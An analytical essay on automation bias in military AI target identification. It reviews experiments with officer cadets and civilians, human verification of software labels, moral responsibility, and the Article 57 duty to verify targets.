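A graded alarm has more than one level, such as red for "probable" and amber for "possible". It shows part of the score that a single label hides. Ideally, people comply with red alarms, check amber ones and have more time for other work. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk built on earlier findings that a third level can improve people's decisions, and compared an ordinary alarm with three-level and four-level versions.

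The advantage of graded alarms may disappear when the data are hard to reach. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, reports two studies in which people handled several tasks at once, with graded alarms and access to the underlying data. When checking was harder, graded alarms were no better than ordinary ones. Changing the proportions of the alarm levels did not affect performance either. One possible explanation is that people stop checking amber alarms when checking is hard, so distinguishing them from other alarms helps less.

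Complying with red alarms without checking them is also a dangerous habit to carry over to targeting. Suppose the software divides the 493 boxes from the earlier example into 100 red ones, of which 70 are right, and 393 amber ones, of which 25 are right. An operator with time for 100 checks would find about 19 real targets by checking boxes at random, but 70 by checking the red ones. If the operator instead accepted the red boxes unchecked to save time, 30 harmless objects would go forward as possible targets. An operator can use the grades to order the checks without letting any box through unchecked.

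### Looking without noticing

An operator who opens the video may still accept a wrong label. The operator may check only part of the evidence, see the tarpaulin on the lorry but explain it away, or look straight at it without taking it in. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, attributed people's acceptance of wrong advice to all three failures. These failures need different remedies. A larger picture may help someone who overlooked the tarpaulin, but it will not help someone who saw it and decided that military lorries have them too.

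*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, links such lapses to attention. People monitor an automated task less well when they have other tasks to do by hand. This fits what happened when the students at the chemical plant also had to exchange coolant.

Displaying evidence can make a wrong output more convincing. *VArify* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking AI answers in food science, states, "Evidence availability does not ensure scrutiny." It cites research in which experts on knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, trusted wrong AI answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking visualisations. A clip that opens beside a label could have the same effect if the operator takes the clip as a sign that somebody has already checked the label.

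Agreement can mislead even a person who has looked carefully. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, describes a study of pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's recommendation matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the error. The researchers call this false confirmation. As in the decoy problem, the second opinion contains the same mistake as the first, and the person takes the agreement as support.

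Surprisingly, time pressure weakened false confirmation in that study. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which also concerns AI advice to pathologists, describes the wider evidence on time pressure and automation bias as mixed, perhaps because the effect depends on the task. An operator with eight seconds cannot inspect a long clip, but more time may not always make people less inclined to follow the software.

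Human checking can make the overall result worse, which is the most serious objection to it. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) reports visual-search experiments in which a person and an aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone. The earlier example shows how this can happen. With one target per 200 objects, the software alone makes 403 mistakes in 20,000 objects, and adding the person's check cuts this to about 54. But if half of the objects are targets, the software alone makes 700 mistakes, and the same check raises this to 1,470 because the person now rejects hundreds of correct boxes. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the check is worth having only in the first case, but it may be worth having in both if a false identification is much worse than a miss.

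### When access to the data helps

Automation bias is much stronger in some settings than in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it persists with newer AI tools, but that its strength and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that matched their work, and the studies that did find it under those conditions reported weaker effects. The survey suggests that many participants elsewhere may have had no incentive to review the advice properly. That is plausible, but the experts also had more skill, so the comparison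 cannot separate the effect of skill from that of motivation. The survey's subtotals for the nine studies add up to ten, so its counts are approximate.

Most of this research is about people who follow wrong advice. Experiments often leave out the other half of the problem, which is what people overlook when the software reports nothing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, acknowledges this limitation in its own design.

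Skill has a large effect in the worked example. If the person inspecting the boxes mistook 40% of harmless objects for targets instead of 10%, a joint "yes" would be right 35% of the time, down from 68%. Someone who has never learned to read infrared video may do no better, even if the clip is easy to open. They may need training, or a colleague who can read the video, more than a better display.

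The effort of checking an AI output matters relative to the effort of doing the task without the aid. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce this over-reliance when verifying the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. For example, if an aid identifies a vehicle as a tank, the operator can easily verify a close-up of the supposed gun barrel, marked on the original frame. A paragraph about why the vehicle is probably a tank is harder to verify because the operator still has to find the barrel. The same summary reports that people rely on the advice less when they have to decide before seeing it. Rieger and Manzey found that an aid reduced the harm done by time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own assessment.

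An operator could therefore record "covered lorry", "armoured vehicle" or "cannot tell" before the label appears. The operator's errors would then depend less on the software's, but an operator with hundreds of boxes would not have time to do this for all of them. At half a minute each, the 493 boxes in the example would take just over four hours. *VArify* also points out that making people pause encourages them to reflect but does not show them where the fault is.

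An operator also needs a reason to doubt the particular box on the screen. The students working with a PPV of 0.1 had a reason every time a light turned red, and they looked. Software that is right nine times in ten gives people much less reason to look. The reason can be a low score, fog over the area, a conflicting sensor report, or a note that this type of vehicle is new to the software. The local PPV would also help, because an operator who knows that only 19% of the boxes in this valley have turned out to be right is more likely to open the video than one who has heard that the software scored 98% in testing.

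## Experiments on target identification with AI advice

In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in Canberra asked officer cadets to watch filmed scenes and decide whether to shoot the person in them. Some scenes carried labels of the kind that vision software produces, and the researchers wanted to know whether a label would change what the cadets did. Unlike participants at the simulated chemical plant, who had to choose whether to look at the evidence, the cadets already had the picture in front of them.

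### Shooting decisions with and without labels

Each cadet played a gunner who controlled a weapon from a shelter 500 metres away and covered colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so the cadets could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot.

The clips lasted about 20 seconds and came in two series. In one, a person in civilian or military clothing came out of a cabin and produced a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past and produced a gun or a phone. The researchers made three versions of every combination, with a correct label, an incorrect label or no label, which gave 24 scenes. They added the labels to the video as text to imitate a commercial product called Athena AI. Each cadet saw 12 scenes, six from each series. The right decision was to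 shoot anyone who produced a weapon and to hold fire otherwise.

In the first round, 54 cadets watched clear video, and the labels made no detectable difference. The researchers suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 other cadets. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%. The change in video quality may not explain the whole drop, because 12 of the 27 were second-year students and none of the first 54 were. Labels again had no statistically significant effect.

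| Correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video, 54 cadets | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred video, 27 cadets | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

The paper presents these figures as results for the rifle and camera scenes alone, but they average to the overall rates, so they almost certainly cover both series. If the scenes were evenly spread, the gap between correct and incorrect labels was only about six decisions out of 216 with clear video and about three out of 108 with blurred video, where it favoured the incorrect labels.

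The camera, which had an unusual shape, caused most of the mistakes. The researchers chose it because soldiers and software both meet objects they have never seen before. Cadets decided wrongly in 38.9% of the rifle and camera scenes with clear video and 51.0% with blurred video, compared with about 6% and 10% of the gun and phone scenes. For a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, the estimated chance of a correct decision in the statistical model was 94% when the person held a rifle and 32% when the person held the camera, where a wrong decision meant shooting. With blurred video, the figures were 87% and 20%.

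The paper nevertheless concludes that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting. It reports that, in clear video, they decided correctly in 96.1% of cases where holding fire was right and 68.9% of cases where shooting was right. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the camera results. They would fit if they meant that 96.1% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of their shots were right. On that reading, the cadets shot too readily, firing in about 68% of the scenes when only about half called for it.

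Labels would have been most useful if they stopped someone from shooting a person who was carrying a camera. But the published models estimate one average effect of labels across armed and unarmed people. If labels prevented some of those shootings but also made some cadets slower to recognise a rifle, that average could be close to zero.

### Why the labels may still matter

The sample was too small to rule out effects that would matter in practice. For a rifle or camera scene in clear video that cadets get right half the time on average, the best estimate is that a correct label leaves that chance unchanged, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 40% to 60%. An aid that raised correct shooting decisions to 60% would be well worth having, while one that lowered them to 40% would be unacceptable.

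The study's largest label estimate came from the blurred version of the same scenes and suggested that cadets did worse without labels. Without a label, an average chance of 50% would fall to about 37%, with an interval from 24% to 51%. This may well be a coincidence, because the study produced eight estimates for labels, and at least one that large would turn up roughly half the time even if labels had no effect. The study had only 27 participants, too few to settle whether the effect is real.

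I would put more weight on the experiment's design, in which half of the labels were wrong. When the only question is whether a person holds a rifle or a camera, a label that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, and a sensible operator ignores it. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. The experiment therefore can't show what they would have done with labels that were right nine times in ten, which is the situation that raises concerns about automation bias.

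*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same experiments by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, adds that the briefing may have produced the result, because it told the cadets that labels could be inaccurate. Another possible explanation it gives is that people are more comfortable relying on their own eyes. It warns that it would be too hasty to conclude that such tools will have no effect in battle. The longer paper is less careful, suggesting that some of the ethical disquiet about vision software is unwarranted, or at least premature. An earlier pilot study by the same group suggested that labels do have some influence.

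The cadets' ratings of how the label had affected them, given after each scene, also suggest that the labels had some influence. Cadets reported a negative effect in 34% of responses to incorrect labels with clear video and 45% with blurred video. In about a fifth of responses in both rounds, they said that an incorrect label had helped. Those cadets had probably misread the scene in the same way as the label, which is the false confirmation that researchers saw in pathologists. However, these ratings show how the cadets felt about the labels, and people are often poor judges of what influenced them.

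The cadets' confidence counts against relying on the video as a safeguard. They remained very confident when they were wrong, and they were more confident in the blurred round than in the clear one. The video gave them a chance to see the camera, but it also convinced those who were wrong that they had seen a weapon. Someone who is sure that the object is a rifle has no reason to consult a label, look longer or ask a colleague.

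The scenes also differed from combat in that the same actors kept reappearing, only a few people were in view, and some cadets felt no urgency. A gunner who has watched a crowded street for six hours might rely on the labels much more, or might stop noticing them.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

The cadets in Canberra saw the label and the scene together. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had people answer first and then gave them advice. This makes the effect of the advice easier to measure, because researchers can see whether people change their answers after receiving it.

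The survey covered about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft in an image belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as wing and tail shape. They practised on five images with feedback and no time limit. They then had 10 seconds for each of five easier images, in which features were partly hidden, and 7 seconds for each of five harder ones, in which one feature was completely hidden.

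After most answers, a supposed team member offered an opinion. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In about one in nine cases, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants changed 23% of the 80,158 answers on which they received advice. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, so it contradicted the first answer about half the time. If participants hardly ever changed an answer that the advice confirmed, they changed roughly 46% of the answers it contradicted.

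People with a moderate background in AI followed AI advice most. Horowitz and Kahn measured this background with an index of knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. With other characteristics held at their averages, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. In their view, people with no background distrust AI, beginners trust it too much, and people with a lot of background are better calibrated.

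The curve appears in the data, but the interpretation goes beyond them. Changing an answer is automation bias only if the person gave the advice more weight than it deserved. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the 5 practice images, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. A person who cannot tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to defer to a system that has supposedly undergone extensive testing. The system in the survey didn't deserve that deference, since its advice was random, but participants couldn't find this out because they received no feedback during the ten test images.

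The evidence on decision quality is better for participants who had done poorly in practice. When they changed an answer on the AI's advice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% among those with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that some of them could judge which advice to take, perhaps by mentally reviewing the remaining features. The pattern doesn't show that AI education caused the improvement, because people who know about AI may differ in many other ways.

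Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public could stand in for the junior military personnel who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ on such a task. Two years after publishing the survey, they tested that assumption at the US Military Academy at West Point.

### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, a West Point researcher, gave the same task to 236 cadets in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers less often and followed wrong advice less often.

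| Measure | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, easier images | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second row covers every answer on which a participant received advice, 2,072 for the cadets and 6,254 for the civilians. The paper's text also gives switching rates of 6.5% for the cadets and 11.6% for the civilians, about half those in the second row. It doesn't define these rates, so they cannot be compared with the 23% from the full survey. In both pairs of rates, the cadets changed their answers much less often than the civilians.

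The last row covers only the easier images, in which a participant could in principle check the advice against what was visible. Its figures are model estimates adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. The intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap. *What is Human in Judgment?* also reports automation bias in 3.9% of the cadets' decisions and 9.0% of the civilians'. These figures are lower, apparently because they are the same mistakes as a share of all the easier images with AI advice, including those on which the advice was right.

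Even the figures of 8.3% and 18.2% understate the difference between the groups. With only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts only a correct first answer, so only people who started out right had a reason to switch. Dividing the figures by practice scores, which roughly indicate how often each group started out right, suggests that cadets abandoned about 11% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and civilians about 35%. The test images were harder than the practice ones, so the true percentages were probably higher, but the gap is likely to remain large.

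The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem, because the paper counts people as following advice only when they changed their answer. Someone who correctly said "enemy", heard the AI say "enemy" and kept the answer would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. The paper uses this method to report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of cadets' decisions and 45.1% of civilians', and to conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

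The totals support this suspicion. If the advice was correct in about half of the cadets' 516 decisions, 229 rejections of correct advice would mean that cadets rejected it almost nine times in ten. It is much more likely that most of them had already answered correctly and saw no need to change. The paper acknowledges that it cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, so its finding that training did not change algorithm aversion has little support. A useful measure would count only the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

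The cadets also paid more attention than comparable civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from a source described as extensively tested as after advice from one described as still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. People should treat an adviser this way when its past results are unavailable, although in this experiment the source described as extensively tested was right no more often than the other.

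### What could explain the difference

*What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that military education and training in AI made the cadets better calibrated, but notes that the experiment cannot prove this. The cadets scored higher on every measure of AI background. But in the statistical model of responses to wrong advice, AI background did not predict who followed the advice, and neither did trust in AI, practice scores, age or sex. Only membership of the West Point group did, and it could be a proxy for many other differences.

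One of them is the date, since Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the civilians in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets took part in 2025. By then, many people had used chatbots and noticed them making confident mistakes. The paper argues that the gap matters little because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That argument addresses people's ability to read the image, but the experiment measures their willingness to believe an AI that contradicts them, and two and a half years of chatbots could easily have changed that willingness. A new survey of American civilians of the same age would show how much of the difference remains.

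The groups also differed in nationality and motivation. The cadets were future US Army officers, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets volunteered through a course and received a few bonus points, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They may have taken more care over the practice images, which would make them better at the task and more confident in their answers even without any special understanding of AI.

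Still, the result counters the assumption that anyone in uniform will defer to a machine. It also shows that designing for soldiers based on surveys of the public is risky. Cadets are not experienced operators either, and *What is Human in Judgment?* calls for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid- and late-career officers, who have worked with military systems for longer and might trust them more or less.

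### Reliable aids and missed targets

In the Canberra and West Point experiments, the machine was wrong about half the time, which probably makes people look more independent than they would be at work. Researchers have a practical reason for using such a high error rate. If an aid is wrong once in a hundred images, each participant has to judge hundreds of images before there is enough wrong advice to analyse. But a military would be unlikely to field an aid that bad, and people treat reliable aids differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

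In *Trust in and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had people use a simulated aid that distinguished friendly soldiers from unknown ones. They varied the aid's reliability and told only some participants how reliable it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others. Although the aid was far simpler than present vision software, the finding is relevant to the cadets in Canberra, who knew that the labels could be wrong but not how often.

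*Target Cuing in Visual Search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999) tested which unmarked objects people overlook during target cueing, in which a display directs attention to a suspected target. Participants searched for targets hidden in terrain. Cues helped them find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Participants could still see the whole scene, so access to the image did not by itself prevent them from missing targets.

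The aircraft experiments made people commit to an answer before they received the advice, which tends to reduce reliance on it, whereas an operator using a map such as Maven's usually sees the AI's box first. West Point cadets who resisted wrong advice about an aircraft they had already identified might have resisted less if the image had been labelled "enemy" from the start.

### The missing comparison

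Participants in both main studies saw the image. The Canberra experiment compared an image alone with an image and a label, and the aircraft experiments compared people's answers to an image before and after advice. These designs measure what a machine's interpretation adds when people can see the image, but not what happens when they have only the interpretation, as an operator with a label-only display does.

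Answering that would take three groups of operators working on the same objects. One group would see only the image, another only the label, and the third both.

| Comparison | What it would measure | Canberra | West Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both v image only | What the label adds | Yes | Yes, as before and after |
| Both v label only | What the image adds | No | No |
| Label only v image only | Whether the label can replace looking | No | No |

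The group with only labels is useful because operators can do more than follow the software, even without the image. Real operators also have a map, the time of day, reports from other units and the option of refusing to decide. They might notice that the "military vehicle" is parked at a market, or they might reject a fifth of the labels at random. An experiment would have to give all three groups this background information and let them answer "cannot tell". Otherwise, the operators with only labels would be less able to judge or reject a label than real operators are.

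The labels should come from real software and be about as reliable as they are in service. Mock labels with random errors leave out the most important pattern, which is that the same objects, such as decoys, can fool both the software and its operators. The researchers would also need to include objects that the software had failed to mark, so that they could count how many each group found.

Such an experiment need not be very large. Suppose operators in one group wrongly pass on 30% of the harmless objects that the software has mislabelled, and those in another wrongly pass on 20%. Each group would need to judge about 290 such objects to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. If the labels are right 90% of the time and each operator judges 100 labelled objects, each will see about ten wrong labels, so 29 operators per group would be enough if their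 decisions were independent. But one person's decisions tend to resemble one another, and a modest correlation of 0.1 would raise the number to about 56 per group, or 168 across three groups. That is fewer than the 236 cadets who took part at West Point, though recruiting 168 serving operators for an hour each would be harder.

The results should give wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, along with the time taken. Average accuracy could hide that one group shot more people with cameras while another let more people with rifles through. Time matters because the group with both might make the fewest mistakes per object but get through only a third of the objects in an hour. The Canberra scenes lasted 20 seconds each and had one person to watch, so the cadets had no reason to trade speed against accuracy.

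## Moral judgement, legal duties and responsibility

Some ethicists would object to removing the video even if such an experiment found that operators with only labels made no more mistakes than operators who also had the video. They would say that an operator needs moral perception, meaning knowledge of the morally relevant facts of a particular situation, and that someone who approves a correct label without that knowledge has not really judged anything.

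### The argument from moral perception

Since the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, soldiers have not been able to escape blame for a crime merely by saying that a superior ordered it. On one philosophical reading of those trials, they must also show that they could not have known the facts that made the order wrong, and that they had no real choice. Blame therefore depends partly on what a soldier could have found out, which for an operator at a screen depends on what the screen shows.

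Applied to labels, the argument has four premises.

1. To use force responsibly, a person must know the morally relevant facts or have a fair chance of finding them out.
2. A label passes on only the kinds of fact that its designers anticipated.
3. In war, a fact that nobody anticipated can decide whether an attack is right.
4. A person with a label-only display has no other way to learn such a fact.

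If all four are true, a person can be formally in charge of an attack but unable to judge whether it is right.

Suppose the software correctly labels a lorry "military vehicle", but the video shows families and mattresses in the back because the army is evacuating a flooded village. The lorry may still be a military target, but the law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. An operator who sees only the label cannot weigh that harm, because they don't know the civilians are there. Designers could add a "civilians aboard" category, but it would not cover a lorry carrying captured soldiers from the operator's own side.

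The second premise is weaker for newer models that describe images in words, since they might well mention the mattresses. But any description short enough to read leaves out most of the picture, and the operator can't tell whether an unmentioned detail was absent from the scene or left out of the description.

The fourth premise fails whenever the operator has another source. For example, a radio call from a unit that watched the lorry leave the village would supply the missing fact without any picture. The argument is therefore strongest against a display that is the operator's only source, and it does not show that every operator needs video. It also does not justify showing as much as possible, since an operator with forty video feeds can overlook the families too.

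### Missing facts, emotional distance and blame

People who object to label-only displays often treat three complaints as one, though each needs a different remedy. The argument above is about missing facts. In this case, software could supply the missing fact with a longer label, such as "military vehicle, 14 civilians aboard".

An operator who learns about families only from a label may feel very little for them. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, uses the term "moral buffer" for the emotional distance that an interface can put between people and the harm they cause. This distance may weaken their sense of accountability. Video might reduce it. Some critics of drone warfare fear that operators see their enemies as blips on a screen, but some drone crews reportedly grew attached to the people they watched and later suffered post-traumatic stress.

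Strong emotion can impair judgement. Fear is one explanation for the 1968 My Lai massacre, in which US soldiers mistook Vietnamese villagers for disguised guerrillas. An operator thousands of miles away has less to fear and may see the facts more clearly, although too little stress can make people inattentive.

If the operator approves an attack based on the label "military vehicle" and the families die, it would be unfair to blame the operator when nothing on the screen could have shown that they were there. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

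The opposite danger is that nobody is to blame. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime, so an operator who honestly believed the lorry carried only soldiers would probably not be guilty of deliberately attacking civilians. The ICRC warns that the way people interact with decision aids may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce.

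One reply is that somebody always decided to deploy the system. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about autonomous weapons, and it is also true of decision aids. But the official who bought the display may have known its error rate, and the commander who chose to use it may have known the area, while neither knew about this lorry. They are responsible for choosing the display, but that is different from being guilty of killing the families.

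Giving operators access to video can make the blame they receive less fair. If a clip is one click away but the operator has only eight seconds per box, investigators can later fault the operator for not opening the clip and overlook the time limit.

### Software in place of human sight

One broader argument is that US military AI is replacing human vision as the basis of what armed forces know. The US military has long described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which people did the observing. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking its sensors and forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, shortens the loop to "sense", "make sense" and "act", and has software extract and combine information directly from the sensors. Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven, said the project would spare people from staring at a video screen for 11 hours at a time.

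According to files that Edward Snowden leaked, a US National Security Agency programme called Skynet searched mobile phone records for patterns of calls and travel typical of al-Qaeda couriers. It gave a very suspicious score to Ahmad Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of Al Jazeera, whose work included interviewing Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders. The display showed movements as coloured lines and dots on a map, which an analyst could not have used to distinguish a reporter from a courier. The analyst needed to know Zaidan's job, which no display of sensor data would have shown.

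The evidence that machines are replacing human sight comes largely from strategy papers and company advertising, which describe what the military hopes to have. According to CSIS, Maven still draws its boxes on live video. For now, it is probably more accurate to say that software increasingly influences which parts of the video people look at.

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that moral agency includes the capacity to take responsibility, which requires adequate knowledge and a decision process that is really one's own. In her view, AI targeting systems undermine both, even when a person has the final say.

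Part of the problem is that people using computers tend to fall back on fast, automatic reasoning, which fits fragments of information into a familiar story and ignores missing evidence. They also do not know how the machine reached its answer. Schwarz gives the example of a neural network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The researchers had deliberately chosen photographs that would teach it this mistake, so the example shows that such a fault can occur but not how common it is.

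The US Army's ATLAS programme aims to let vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand. The software lists "objects of interest", and the crew chooses from them. Schwarz worries that a system built for speed makes acting on its suggestions seem urgent and leaves little time for slow ethical reasoning.

Schwarz doubts that people can keep enough control over such weapons for their decisions to be morally meaningful, though she still values meaningful human control as a legal minimum. Her argument gives good reasons to expect difficulty but does not show that it is permanent. The students at the simulated chemical plant usually checked their alarms when they had time and clear information. Designers can provide some of the conditions that Schwarz finds missing, at least for a system that identifies vehicles and leaves the attack to people.

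### Cameras, human reports and accuracy

A remote operator never sees the battlefield directly, so it may seem arbitrary to distinguish a picture from a label. Both reach the operator from a sensor through software, and a picture can also leave out the decisive fact. For example, a white flag may look like any other piece of cloth on an infrared screen.

An operator watching video can notice things that nobody anticipated when the system was built, such as mattresses. A fixed list of labels can include mattresses only if somebody thought of them beforehand. Video adds very little when the picture is poor, for example when a lorry is only six pixels long.

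Pictures can also mislead. Schwarz cites the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who describes how drone operators fill the gaps in ambiguous footage with a story and then interpret what they see to fit it. The cadets in Canberra who shot people holding cameras had those people in full view. The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further, suggesting that because people judge badly under stress, it might be better to take them out of some decisions altogether.

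Defenders of moral perception can reply that seeing the facts makes good judgement possible but does not guarantee it. This reply preserves their argument, but it does not justify any particular display. If tests showed that operators given video attacked more civilians than operators given labels, it would be perverse to insist on video on grounds of responsibility.

Commanders have long relied on other people's reports, and this is not generally considered irresponsible, but they can question the person reporting. If a scout reports an army lorry on the north road, the commander can ask whether anyone was in the back, and the scout can say that they couldn't see. Schwarz argues that an operator usually knows something of a human commander's training, preferences and biases, and can use this to judge whether to challenge an order to kill, but has no comparable knowledge of an opaque machine.

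The contrast between human and machine sources is not sharp. A commander can't question a written report that has passed through three headquarters, but a model that discusses images can answer some questions. Its answers may be wrong, but so may a tired scout's. An army can also test software on 10,000 pictures, which it cannot do with a scout. The scout's main advantages are being answerable for the report and being able to object to the attack. A label with no clip, no confidence score and nobody to call is more like an anonymous note, and a commander would find it hard to justify a strike based on one.

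Whether civilians survive may matter more than any of this. Relying on software could save lives if it mistakes fewer farm lorries for military ones than people do, but better labels would not show which military vehicles have civilians aboard. Suppose that of 1,000 boxes labelled "military vehicle", 20 contain civilian vehicles, and that 3% of the other 980, about 29, contain military vehicles with civilians aboard. A test of the labels would find only the 20 mistakes. A better model that halved them would leave 10 civilian vehicles and about 30 military ones carrying civilians. The total would fall by only about a fifth, from about 49 to 40, because the label identifies the type of vehicle and not who is inside.

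The better model would still be worth having, and giving it up for the sake of moral perception would be hard to defend to the people in those nine vehicles. Schwarz, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, stresses that only a human can show mercy. But operators can show mercy only to people they know about, which is a reason to tell operators more rather than to use a worse classifier. Operators could have both the better label and the picture if they had time to look.

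### The duty to verify targets

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty as customary law, which binds all states. States commonly define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

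The article doesn't mention images, and no general rule requires somebody to look at a sensor rendering before every attack. Whether the duty requires it in a particular case depends on what else the attackers know, how much they could learn by looking and how long looking would take.

In the earlier example, only 19% of the boxes were right. If a clip were available and the operator had several minutes to spare, an attack based on the label alone would be very hard to reconcile with Article 57, because opening the clip would be easy and would often show that the label was wrong. If the label were right 98% of the time, it would be less clear whether the attack complied. The protocol sets no percentage at which verification is complete, but it does require attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

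Other evidence may replace the clip. For example, a soldier near the lorry may have identified it and seen who was in the back. Sometimes there is too little time to watch a clip. If an anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second appears on a frigate's radar 30 kilometres away, it will arrive in 100 seconds, and the crew has to respond well before that.

The ICRC comes close to treating a cross-check as a legal requirement. It states that anyone who relies solely on one decision aid's output to decide that an object is a lawful target is unlikely to meet the duty to assess information from all available sources. This is the ICRC's interpretation, not a court ruling. The cross-check need not use an image, but a second program that labelled the same photograph would add little.

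The duty to do what is feasible to identify targets covers planning as well as the operator's decision. This makes it harder for a state to reduce its duty by building a poor display, such as one that leaves the video on a different network, where the operator cannot feasibly open it in time. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor in The Hague concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify them. It also allowed commanders and aircrew some discretion over which means to use. On this view, a military that adopts label-only displays for choosing targets should be able to explain why it left out the video.

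Attackers also create some of their own time pressure. The ICRC quotes Holland Michel, who reports estimates that software could cut some target searches from hours to minutes and others from minutes to seconds. The ICRC also points out that military practice recognises "tactical patience", or slowing down on purpose, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. An attacker who could safely have waited ten minutes has a weak excuse if the attacker's own procedures gave the operator only ten seconds to check.

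Even after somebody approves an attack, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If families climb into a lorry after the approval, the software's label for it will still be "military vehicle", so somebody has to keep watching or the software has to detect the change and give a warning.

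How much a label helps to verify a target also depends on what makes the target lawful. Under the protocol, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. Software can learn the shape of a tank, which is military by nature, but a farm lorry becomes a target only through something such as its use to carry ammunition, which its shape does not reveal. The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting others to objects that are military by nature. The same distinction applies to decision aids, where labels most need other evidence to support them if the object is not military by nature.

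### National policies and the UN talks

Most official policy on human judgement covers military AI in general or autonomous weapons, and very little covers what a display should contain. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to addressing automation bias. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits, make judgements that fit the context and are less prone to automation bias. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but it is not legally binding. Its remedy for automation bias is mainly training, and it includes no commitment to let users see the evidence. Training is a doubtful substitute for that access, because a well-trained operator who distrusts a label still needs something to check it against.

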